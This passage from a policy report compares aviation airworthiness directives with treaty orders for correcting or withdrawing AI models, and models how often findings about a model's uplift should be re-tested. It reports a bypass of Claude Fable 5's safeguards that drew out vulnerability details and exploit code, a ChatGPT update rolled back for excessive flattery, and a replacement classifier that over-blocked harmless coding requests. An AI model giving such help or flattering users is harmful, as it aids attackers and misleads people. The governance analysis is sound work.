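Europe also checks whether each aircraft complies with its directives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/100* (2026) sets out the current rules, which have applied since August. An aircraft may not fly without a valid airworthiness review certificate, which lasts one year. The reviewer inspects the aircraft and its records, and must be satisfied that the owner has complied with all applicable directives, corrected or properly deferred known defects, and recorded every modification.

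The organisation that manages the aircraft can extend the certificate twice, by a year each time, if it has managed the aircraft throughout and has no reason to doubt that the aircraft is airworthy. A full review may therefore happen only every third year.

European aviation thus combines permanent approval of the design with short-term approval of each aircraft. The American system relies less on end dates. Under the eCFR's *§ 21.181 Duration*, an individual aircraft's certificate also stays in effect as long as the aircraft is registered in the United States and the owner keeps up the required maintenance.

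The yearly review does not re-examine the design. If the type has a fault the authority has not recognised, no directive covers it, and a perfectly maintained aircraft still passes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it used only one sensor at a time. The FAA approved the design in March 2017, according to Fortune (2019). On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The US transport department's inspector general later found that FAA engineers had not fully understood MCAS until after that crash. The Columbian reports that Boeing had mentioned a change to the system in briefings but minimised its significance.

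The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days after the crash. It ordered airlines to add crew instructions to the flight manual but did not require any software changes. U.S. House of Representatives (2019), a briefing paper for a congressional hearing, notes that the directive relied on existing procedures.

In December 2018 the FAA predicted about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the 737 MAX fleet if Boeing did not correct MCAS, assuming that 99 crews in 100 would react correctly. Congressional investigators later published the analysis. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

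If the estimated fifteen crashes were spread over 4,800 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 45 years, the rate would be about 2 crashes per 100 million hours. That is low enough that EASA's formula would allow about two years to correct the fault. But on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. The MAX fleet had probably flown about a million hours by then, so the observed rate was around 2 crashes per million hours, roughly a hundred times the estimated rate and at the level where EASA's guidance calls for grounding.

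The assumption about crews was probably the main weakness. Of the three crews known to have faced the fault, one recovered with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit and two crashed. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that was moving the tail surface, as the procedure required, but could not move it by hand at the speed they were flying.

China and the EU grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did. The FAA's order came on 13 March, according to its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020). The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that later investigations identified seven safety issues.

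The FAA let the aircraft return to service, with conditions, on 18 November 2020. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the 2018 directive and required new flight-control software. Before each aircraft carried passengers again, airlines also had to change some of its wiring, test its sensors and make a test flight. The FAA separately required new pilot training.

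A five-year certificate would have expired in 2022, three years after the second crash. With a one-year term, the first renewal would have been due in March 2018, before either crash, when FAA engineers did not yet understand MCAS. The second would have been due in March 2019, the month of the Ethiopian crash. By then the FAA had estimated 15 future crashes, and it would have had to justify renewing the certificate instead of leaving it in place. That might have led it to ground the aircraft in time, but it could equally have granted a short extension until Boeing finished the software.

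### The Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down and lost height, and several people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a computer that controls the aircraft's elevators and ailerons. A recent software version had made the computer vulnerable. On 28 November, EASA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, with an exception for a few positioning flights without passengers.

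About 6,000 aircraft were affected. For most of them, mechanics only had to reload the previous software version, which took a few hours. Some older aircraft needed different hardware. By 1 December, Airbus reported that airlines had fewer than 100 left to modify.

This was unusually easy because the earlier version had a long safety record, airlines could still get it, and each airline knew which of its aircraft had the new one.

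An expiry date on the A320's 1988 type certificate would not have helped, because a later software update introduced the fault. A renewal review could have caught the fault only if it fell in the short period between the update and the JetBlue flight, and if the reviewer thought to test the new software against solar radiation. A better test at the time of the update would have been more likely to find it.

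### The MD-11

On 4 November 2025, the left engine and the structure attaching it to the wing came off a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft crashed just beyond the airport, killing at least 14 people. Four days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive barring MD-11s from flying until their owners had inspected them and made any necessary corrections using an FAA-approved method. It then extended the order to related types, including the DC-10.

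The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, found fatigue cracks in the metal lugs that held the rear of the engine mount. The aircraft had made about 21,000 flights, but the maintenance programme did not require a special inspection of those lugs until about 29,000.

The NTSB also found that Boeing, which took over the MD-11's manufacturer in 1997, had known about failures of a bearing in the same mount. In 2011, Boeing had written to operators about four failures on three aircraft. It told them the problem would not endanger flight and recommended visual inspections, which they were free to skip. The FAA did not issue a directive.

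Expiry would have been most likely to help in this case. The FAA certified the MD-11 in 1990, so on a five-year cycle its certificate would have come up for renewal in 2015, four years after Boeing's letter. If the renewal had required Boeing to list every known failure of an engine mount, an FAA engineer might have questioned Boeing's judgment that the failures were harmless, but might also have accepted it. Without a directive, inspectors doing the yearly check on individual aircraft would have had nothing to enforce.

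Stricter reporting rules could have led to the same review without an expiry date. If Boeing had had to report every engine mount failure to the FAA, however dangerous Boeing thought it was, the FAA could have judged the danger for itself in 2011.

### What an order could require of an AI model

An authority could apply the two-part test to AI models with little change, asking whether a model's uplift exceeds the limit in at least one deployment and whether the same is likely in others. If one company fine-tuned its copy of M on weapons research, State A could send an order to that company alone. If someone published a prompting method that raised M's uplift for everyone, State A would need an order covering every deployment and might have to test similar models.

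EASA's directives cover every aircraft on which a faulty part could be installed, even if the part isn't there now. An order about M should likewise cover models that other companies have built from it.

| Order | Closest aviation case | When it would help with M | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | A320 | An update raised the uplift | Better elicitation may work on the earlier version too |
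| Restrict users or tools | The MAX directive of 2018, which changed how crews operated the aircraft | The uplift depends on certain tools or large token budgets | Users may find the same tools elsewhere |
| Add or repair safeguards | The MAX directive of 2020 | Software can recognise the dangerous requests | Users may find a way past them |
| Withdraw the model | MD-11 | Any cause, if the developer controls every copy | All legitimate users lose the model |

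An order to return to an earlier version is the easiest to carry out, provided the developer has kept that version. OpenAI voluntarily returned to an earlier version of ChatGPT in April 2025 after an update made it excessively flattering.

Safeguards are harder to fit into the treaty. State A tests M with its safeguards off, so new safeguards could not bring the measured uplift back below 2. The treaty could accept them as an alternative method of compliance, but State B would have to trust that they work. The 2018 MAX directive carried a similar risk because it relied on an optimistic guess about how well crews would follow a procedure.

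An authority could not use EASA's formula to set the deadline, because nobody can estimate how many catastrophes M causes per hour of use. It could still rank cases roughly by urgency. If specialists needed weeks of work to raise M's upper estimate to 2.1, the developer might get three months to retrain M. If a public prompt raised the estimate to 4, the developer should probably restrict M the same day.

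### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The United States has already used a different legal power to suspend a model because of a misuse risk. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and gave selected partners Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using either one. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile users could get past the models' safeguards.

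Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

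This took effect faster than any airline could ground a fleet. In a log that the programmer Simon Willison kept, a test request to Fable 5 succeeded at 6:57 pm Pacific time and the next one, about a minute later, failed (Willison, 2026).

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. During that time, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

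Anthropic disputes that the technique was dangerous. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration code. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers little or no uplift over the tools they already had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but an independent tester could check it by repeating the comparison.

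The episode shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn within hours, but here the government used a law designed for another purpose. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so the order targeted foreign users, although the fault was in the safeguards. Americans also lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. An order modelled on an airworthiness directive would have named the bypass, required a fix and stated what the company had to show before it could restore access.

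Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such a bypass. It proposes scoring each bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The scale could help an authority set deadlines, but the companies drafting it would also be subject to the orders.

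### Finding every deployment and having the power to act

An aviation authority can send a directive to the right people because every civil aircraft has a registration number and a recorded owner. Anthropic offers Fable 5 through its own services and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Other companies build products on such models, and their customers may not know which model they are using. If State A ordered M's developer to return to version 1, a bank running version 3 on its own computers might never hear of the order.

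A treaty could require a register that lists who runs M, which version, with which tools and since when. State B could see how many deployments of each version exist and, after an order, how many had complied, without needing the names of private customers. The register would have to cover companies that run modified copies, which is difficult if the developer has licensed M widely.

State A would also need the legal power to order a fix. The EU's AI Office can already request corrective measures, but California's SB 53 doesn't set up a system for binding corrections to models. As with airworthiness directives, each day of operation in breach of an order could count as a separate violation, so that a large company couldn't delay a fix by paying a single fine.

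State B couldn't order anything, because M's developer is outside its jurisdiction. China and the EU could protect their own passengers from the MAX by closing their airspace to it, whatever the FAA decided. State B has a harder problem, because even if it bans M at home, an attacker in a third country can still use M against it. It therefore depends on State A's order more than China and the EU depended on the FAA.

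### Copies that nobody can recall

All of this assumes that the developer or its customers can change every copy of the model, which they cannot do if its weights are open. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded M's published parameters and State A then orders everyone to delete M or install a safer version. Even if 99% comply, 100 copies remain. Anyone who wanted M for an attack is likely to have kept a copy, since they have the strongest reason not to comply.

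Airlines obey directives partly because the law requires it and partly because they don't want their aircraft to crash. Cheating is also hard, because aircraft have to use airports and airspace where officials can check them. Someone misusing M on a private computer wants the ability the order is meant to remove, and officials can't see the computer.

Releasing a corrected version of an open-weight model doesn't help, because attackers can keep the old one. Airbus's fix ended the danger because airlines loaded the older software it supplied. A recall of M, like that of the ASR hip, could stop the supply of new copies but would leave the existing ones in place.

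An order would still have some effect on a large model. At one byte per parameter, Reflection AI's Beam takes up about 500 gigabytes, which would fill at least seven H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people use such a model through a company that runs it for them, and State A could order those companies to stop. It could also have the files removed from download sites. These measures would stop casual users, but a determined attacker with a saved copy could rent seven chips for a few hundred dollars a day, and a compressed version would need fewer chips.

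The Fable 5 case had the same gap. Anthropic found that other models could reproduce the disputed results, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes the parameters of its Kimi K2 models. The American order could suspend Fable 5, but it could not have removed the same ability from copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded.

A correction can reach every copy of an open-weight model only before release. State A could require the developer to run M on its own servers for a trial period, perhaps six months, while testers looked for new elicitation methods and the developer watched for misuse. If they found a problem, the authority could still order a fix that reached every user. The developer would publish the parameters only after M had passed a second test with the best methods available by then. The trial would delay researchers and small companies that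 need their own copies, and it could not rule out someone inventing a new elicitation method after release.

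## Choosing between expiry and reopening

If Model M runs only on its developer's servers, State A can order a correction on the day it learns that M has crossed the treaty's limit. How long the danger lasts then depends mainly on how long State A takes to find out. An expiry rule makes State A check M on fixed dates, while a reopening rule lets it wait for evidence.

### How long a false finding survives

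Under an expiry rule, State A re-tests M every T months. If each re-test has the same independent chance, s, of catching a false finding, the delay formula for renewals shortens to:

delay with expiry alone = T(1/s − 1/2)

Under a reopening rule, State A re-tests M only after a signal, such as a published prompting method or an employee's report. The delay is then w, the average wait for a signal that exposes the problem.

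A treaty could use both, so that a false finding ends with the signal or the re-test, whichever comes first. If the re-test always catches the problem and signals arrive at a constant average rate, the delay is:

delay with both = w[1 − (w/T)(1 − exp(−T/w))]

For T = 12 and w = 10, this gives about 4.2 months. The table shows average delays in months for a 12-month term, including cases where the re-test misses some problems.

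| Rule | Re-test catches every problem | Half | One in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | 6 | 18 | 54 |
| Surveillance alone, w = 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both, w = 10 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| Surveillance alone, w = 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both, w = 60 | 5.6 | 14 | 28 |

With signals every ten months, expiry alone is quicker than surveillance alone only if the re-tests are good. But ten months would be a short wait. Among drugs that had a safety event after going on sale, the first typically came after 4.2 years, and drug regulators receive far more reports of harm than anyone is likely to receive about M. If a signal takes five years to arrive, adding surveillance to a good yearly re-test shortens the delay by less than two weeks.

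### A repeated test with the same blind spot

The figures for imperfect re-tests depend on each re-test having an independent chance of finding the problem. But a test often misses a problem for a reason that will still apply the next year. If State A's token cap is too low for any model to finish UK AISI's long network attack, M will fail the attack at every renewal, and State A will renew the finding each time.

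Suppose State B thinks there is a 30% chance that M's finding is false, and that State A's test catches half of false findings. After M passes once, the chance drops to about 18%. If each re-test independently had the same 50% chance of catching a false finding, three more passes would lower it to about 3%. But if the test always detects half of the possible problems and never detects the others, the three extra passes add no information, and the chance stays at 18%. State A would find the detectable problems after six months on average and would never find the others.

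A renewal is therefore worth doing only if the test has kept up with what attackers can do. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI tests, includes an item on the events that should make evaluators reconsider a test, such as saturation, contamination and changes in the models. A treaty could require such a list for each test and require State A to explain at every renewal what it had changed since the last one.

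Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators who get three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or re-run failed tests, so an authority that rushes its renewals will tend to repeat last year's test.

### How often to re-test

Shorter terms cost more, and an authority can balance that cost against the harm of relying on false findings. Let C be the cost of one re-test, L the monthly chance that a finding becomes false, and D the cost of each month in which people rely on a false finding. Testing every T months costs C/T a month. If re-tests catch every problem, a false finding survives for T/2 months on average, so false findings cost about L × D × T/2 a month. The total is:

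monthly cost = C/T + L D T/2

Frequent testing makes the first term large, and infrequent testing makes the second term large. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at:

T = √(2C/(L D))

With C = $0.5 million, D = $1 million and L = 0.03, the best interval is about 5.8 months, at a total cost of about $173,000 a month. Missing the best interval moderately isn't very expensive. Testing every three months would cost about $212,000 a month, and testing every year about $222,000.

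#### Three guesses

All three inputs are guesses. The estimate of C is the easiest to improve, because an authority will soon have its own bills for both automated tests and trials with people.

No one has measured L. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) addresses a related question by auditing 40 studies of generative AI. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared, and only three studies had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. The sample was hand-picked, and the 281 days can't be used as an estimate of L, because Iacono asks how soon newer models overtake a study, whereas a finding about M concerns only M. He declines to estimate a general rate of decay, but argues that claims about what a model can do age faster than claims about how people learn and work. Uplift findings contain both kinds of claim, so their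 parts may need different dates.

D is the least reliable estimate. In most months a false finding about M would do no harm, but in one month it might lead to thousands of deaths. Averaging the two requires a probability, and Carpenter and Ezell point out in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that nobody knows whether regulators can assign probabilities to the harms of advanced AI.

Because of the square root, a mistake in any one input has a smaller effect on the best interval. If D is ten times higher than assumed, the interval falls from 5.8 months to 1.8. Mistakes in L and D can compound, however. If both are ten times higher, the best interval is about two and a half weeks, and if both are ten times lower, it is nearly five years, a range that would include almost any term a negotiator wanted.

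#### What the formula can settle

The formula is more useful for comparing a better test with a more frequent one. If each re-test has only an independent 50% chance of catching a problem (s = 0.5), the best interval shrinks to 3.3 months and the total cost rises to $300,000 a month. A test that costs twice as much and catches everything would be best every 8.2 months, for a total of about $245,000 a month. In general, a perfect test gives a lower total cost if it costs less than 2/s − 1 times as much as the weaker one. That limit is three times as much for s = 0.5 and nine times for s = 0.2. L and D cancel out, so the limit doesn't depend on their estimates.

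Surveillance also lengthens the best interval between tests, because it will reveal some problems before the next test. If signals expose a false finding after ten months on average, State A's best interval rises from 5.8 months to about 7.4.

### Twenty models and ten teams

Suppose State A has 20 models in use and tests each one in three domains (biological, chemical and cyber) twice a year, close to the interval of 5.8 months. That makes 120 re-tests a year, which at four weeks each take 480 weeks of work. A team that works 48 weeks a year can do 12, so State A needs ten full-time teams for re-tests alone.

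Four weeks is a reasonable allowance for a re-test. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, quotes the EU Code as calling at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks. Real tests are usually shorter. According to the list, METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 in 2025, while UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. If State A allowed one week per re-test, two or three teams would be enough, but they would be running the kind of hurried test that is most likely to have a blind spot.

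Cost is also a problem. At $0.5 million each, 120 re-tests a year would cost $60 million. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate column by Lee and Hedlin, puts the annual budget of the main US federal testing centre at $15 million and UK AISI's at almost $90 million. The re-tests alone would cost four times the US centre's budget.

An authority could instead test most often where a finding is most likely to fail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer that sets "alert thresholds" below its dangerous levels, so that a model that tests below a threshold should not reach the dangerous level before the next assessment. The developer says it may test more often if progress is too fast for this safety buffer. The reviewers gave this part of its framework a score of only 10%, because the developer doesn't describe the buffer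 or explain how it decides how often to test.

A treaty could define the buffer in terms of the limit. M, with an upper estimate of 1.8 against a limit of 2, would get a short term, and a model at 1.1 would get a long one. If five of State A's 20 models were close to the limit and stayed on the half-yearly schedule, while the authority re-tested the other 15 every two years, the total would fall to about 53 re-tests a year, which would take four to five teams. The main risk is a sudden jump like the one Project Naptime produced with GPT-4 Turbo. A buffer large enough to absorb such a jump would leave almost no model with a long term.

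### Certificates that depend on their assumptions

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify AI companies' safety claims, using deep access to non-public information. An auditor's conclusion would be valid only while its assumptions hold, and a material change would downgrade it automatically. The scheme would use neither a single expiry schedule nor open-ended certificates.

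Under one proposal, a conclusion can carry a time limit, or the company can hold a "live" certificate. To keep the certificate live, the company maintains an up-to-date record of the assumptions behind it, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these assumptions changes materially, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until the auditor reviews it.

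Auditors would also match the frequency of checks to the speed of change. A company's governance might need a deep review once or twice a year, and a new release or a serious incident would prompt a separate review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as the model's responses to customers.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on how large a change has to be before an auditor must certify again. They also warn auditors against overreacting, since companies update AI systems far more often than most regulated products.

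Live certificates would have a further weakness for uplift findings. The record covers the company's own actions, but someone outside the company can find a better elicitation method without any change to M's configuration. State A could partly close this gap by adding an assumption that no known method raises M's screening score above the agreed margin. Someone would still have to watch for such methods, and the certificate would stay valid if nobody did. A time limit applies without monitoring, so it would be the safer of the two suggestions for State B.

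### The case for open-ended validity

The best argument against fixed expiry dates is that they waste testers' time. With L = 0.03 and re-tests every six months, a finding has about a 16% chance of becoming false between tests. About 100 of the 120 re-tests a year would therefore confirm what State A already believed. An authority that assigned the same ten teams to suspicious cases could investigate each one for months and develop new methods as it went. Iacono makes a similar point about research, where he considers a full rerun after every model release costly and often unnecessary.

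Aviation authorities and, increasingly, EU medicines regulators work this way. They can do so because they have strong powers and a constant supply of evidence. To do the same for M, State A would need the power to demand the model, the test logs and a sealed copy of the tested version. It would also need powers to order a re-test at the developer's expense, restrict M during the review and punish anyone who hid a bad result.

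Dealing repeatedly with the same companies might also help. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies try to stay on good terms with regulators because their future profits depend on the next approval. AI developers release new models much more often than drug companies release new drugs, so a developer that expected to need State A's clearance again in a few months would have good reason to cooperate over M now.

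But companies become less diligent once they have permission to sell. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments. Under an expiry rule, a company has to finish the work or lose its approval, whereas under open-ended validity the regulator has to press the company to finish.

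Re-tests that confirm earlier findings are also less wasteful than they look. State A can't tell in advance which 100 findings are still true, and State B would learn something from each honest pass that it couldn't learn if State A reported nothing.

### How far the drug model fits AI

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI yet meets the conditions that make drug approval work. The FDA regulates a specific molecule from a known company. It can see whether the company has run its trials, it knows most of the ways a drug can injure people, and it can count the injuries. With advanced AI, downstream companies can fine-tune a model or build new software around it, and regulators may struggle to decide what counts as a new product. Companies can develop models without regulators knowing, and developers abroad may face looser rules or none.

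These problems weaken both kinds of rule. An expiry date on M's finding is of little use if nobody can tell whether a modified copy is still M. The lack of large samples and well-defined harms weakens reopening more, because reopening relies on evidence from use. A scheduled re-test needs only volunteers or automated tasks, and researchers have measured uplift in recent trials, though imprecisely.

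Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of drug-style approval for AI. They treat regulation as something that governments learn by doing. American drug law developed that way, with powers of correction coming before systematic approval. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let officials inspect medicines already on sale and remove them. Officials began reviewing medicines before sale only in the 1930s, and companies had to prove that their drugs worked only after 1962. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that a government that learns from its mistakes may not recover from the worst ones, a warning that applies particularly to AI weapons assistance.

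### A mixed rule

A treaty could combine three conditions. A finding would not cover a materially changed version, evidence could reopen it at any time, and it would expire on a fixed date if neither a change nor evidence had led to a new test. Others, including Zietsman in his principle on staleness, have proposed much the same combination. Charnock and colleagues, writing about embedded evaluators, recommend continuous assessment with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. They accept periodic visits with follow-up after such events as an interim arrangement, but not as equivalent to continuous assessment.

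Suppose State A clears model M in month 0 for twelve months. In month 4 the developer connects M to laboratory software. The old finding doesn't cover the new configuration, which needs its own clearance before use. Customers can go on using M without the software. In month 7 researchers publish a prompting method that raises the cyber scores of several similar models by more than the agreed margin. State A reopens the cyber part of the finding and re-tests M with the new method. M passes, and the cyber part now lapses in month 19. The biological and chemical parts still lapse in month 12, because nobody has tested them again.

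Each date should run from the test itself, since otherwise State A could extend an old result by reissuing the paperwork.

The mixed rule has drawbacks. It gives the parties three things to argue about, and the definition of a material change is the hardest of them. A developer could describe a large change as a small one, or divide it into steps. If signals are rare, State A will normally discover problems through the "last resort" of the expiry date, as the five-year case in the table of delays shows. It would then be a mistake to set a very long validity period on the assumption that evidence will usually arrive first.

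### Reopening a finding between rival states

The arithmetic so far assumes that State A is an authority that wants to know the truth about M. State B can't assume that, so the treaty has to settle who may reopen a finding, what evidence they need, who must prove what, and what happens to M in the meantime.

No agreement between rival states does this yet. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release.

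Such a channel could carry a warning that M has become more dangerous, but the receiving state could do nothing. It might not even have the information to reply, because no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, as Lee and Hedlin point out. They expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

President Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and President Xi did agree that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from their talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a text, neither side could say who has to prove a breach.

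#### Who may reopen

The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows how much power a home government has when it alone decides. The US order took effect immediately. The order letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The government lifted its restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department can reimpose them if circumstances change. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". Customers abroad had also lost access to the model, and their governments had played no part in the decision to restrict it.

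State B could not send such a letter about M. If only State A may reopen the finding, State B must rely on State A to investigate its own industry. If any state may reopen it and M must go offline during the review, a rival could shut down State A's best models one after another by filing complaints.

One compromise would let any party request a reopening and have a small technical panel decide only whether the evidence meets a standard fixed in advance. The parties would have to agree on the panel's members, and rivals may find that as hard as agreeing on the limit. The treaty could also cap how many requests a state may have open at once.

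#### What counts as evidence

State B could try many methods on M and report only the one that worked. If each method has a 5% chance of making a compliant model look as if it had crossed the limit, and State B tries 20 methods independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The panel should therefore repeat the reported method on new tasks that State B hasn't seen.

The quality of the evidence matters even when State B is honest. If the panel initially puts the chance that M's finding is false at 30%, and M then fails a test that catches 80% of false findings and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, that chance rises to 87%. If the test wrongly flags 40% of true findings instead, the chance rises only to 46%.

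State B may also be unwilling to show State A its method, because the method could reveal what State B's intelligence services can do and help others misuse M. State B could give the method to the panel alone, but State A would then have to accept a result it couldn't check.

#### Who has to prove what

A model can pass or fail on the same measurement, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a new trial puts M's uplift at 1.9, with an interval from 1.4 to 2.6. M fails if State A must show that it is within the limit, because the upper end of the interval is above 2. M passes if State B must show that it is over the limit, because the lower end is below 2.

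State A had to meet the stricter test in month 0, when the treaty applied the limit to the upper end. It would be odd to relax the standard just when new evidence had cast doubt on M. But if any complaint obliged State A to prove its case again, State B could impose an expensive trial whenever it liked. The treaty could divide the burden. State B would first have to produce a result that the panel can reproduce, and State A would then have to show again that the upper end is below 2.

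State A might then refuse to hand over M or its test logs. For company audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as accounting standards already provide, and that disputes go to arbitration. Under the treaty, an unjustified refusal could end M's clearance. State A would sometimes be protecting a real military secret, but it would still lose the clearance unless the arbitrator accepted that reason.

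Even full cooperation may leave State B unsure. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and say that the top two are not yet feasible. In their scheme, auditors can rule out significant deception by the organisation they are auditing only at the highest level.

#### M's status during a review

If State A suspends M during every review, it will often punish a compliant model. If it never does, a dangerous model stays available for as long as the review takes. Let p be the chance that M is over the limit, D the monthly cost of leaving a dangerous model available, and S the monthly cost to customers and the developer of suspending a compliant one. Suspension is the better choice if p × D is greater than (1 − p) × S, which means:

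p > S/(S + D)

With D at $1 million and S at $4 million, State A should suspend M only if p is above 80%. The strong evidence in the earlier example (87%) would justify suspension, but the weak evidence (46%) would not. A narrower restriction could be justified on weaker evidence. If State A could remove the danger by switching off one tool, at a cost of $0.25 million a month, the threshold would be 20%. These figures are guesses too, and for a model that might help someone cause mass deaths, D could be so large that almost any credible evidence would justify a suspension.

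A review also needs a deadline, or State A could keep M "under review" for years. The table shows how the mixed rule might handle each case.

| What happens | Who must prove what | M's status meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The developer makes a material change | The developer, that the new version gives no more help than the margin allows | The old version stays available and the new one waits |
| A state presents evidence of higher uplift | That state, that the panel can reproduce the result; then State A, that the upper end is still below 2 | Available, restricted or suspended, depending on the strength of the evidence, for at most 90 days |
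| State A refuses access | State A, that it has an adequate reason | Clearance ends unless an arbitrator accepts the reason |
| The fixed date passes | State A, with a new test | "Renewal pending" during a short grace period, then no clearance |

If M were an open-weight model, a suspension would reach only the hosted copies.

### Should adverse findings expire too?

An adverse finding is a judgment that a model exceeds the prohibited level. If a clearing finding about M lapses after twelve months, it may seem fair for an adverse one to lapse too, because tests produce errors in both directions. The treaty also uses the upper end of the interval, so a small trial can lead to an adverse finding against a harmless model. The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues would have failed a limit of 2, even though the trial didn't establish any uplift.

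Yet a finding that clears a model weakens over time as people discover new ways to use it, while a finding of uplift does not. If testers have got prohibited help from M, the same methods will keep working on that version. If the finding against M expired automatically after a year, the developer could wait and then offer the same dangerous model again.

The parties also have unequal incentives to look for errors. A developer with an adverse finding loses business every month and will ask for a new test as soon as it has grounds. Nobody in State A gains much by showing that a clearing finding is false, so the treaty needs to set an expiry date that forces a review. Adverse findings could therefore stand without an expiry date, as long as the developer has a right to reopen them by presenting new evidence.

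That right needs a limit. If a test wrongly passes 20% of the models that exceed the threshold, a developer that could try five times and keep its best result would have a 67% chance of getting such a model cleared. State A would have to combine the results of all the trials, including the failures.

An adverse finding can also become false under the treaty's terms if a free model raises the success rate of novices without M. The developer could then ask for clearance even though M gives users the same help as before. The treaty could prevent this by limiting the comparison group to the tools available in a particular year.

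If the developer repairs M instead, the new version needs its own clearance, and the adverse finding should stay on record for the old one. Companies that host old versions need to know about the finding, and so does anyone who might later order a return to an earlier version.

An accusation that the panel hasn't confirmed needs different treatment. If State B could announce that M was over the limit and leave the charge standing indefinitely, it could damage State A's companies without proving anything. Such a claim could lapse after, say, six months unless the panel had reproduced the result. State B could refile it only with new evidence.
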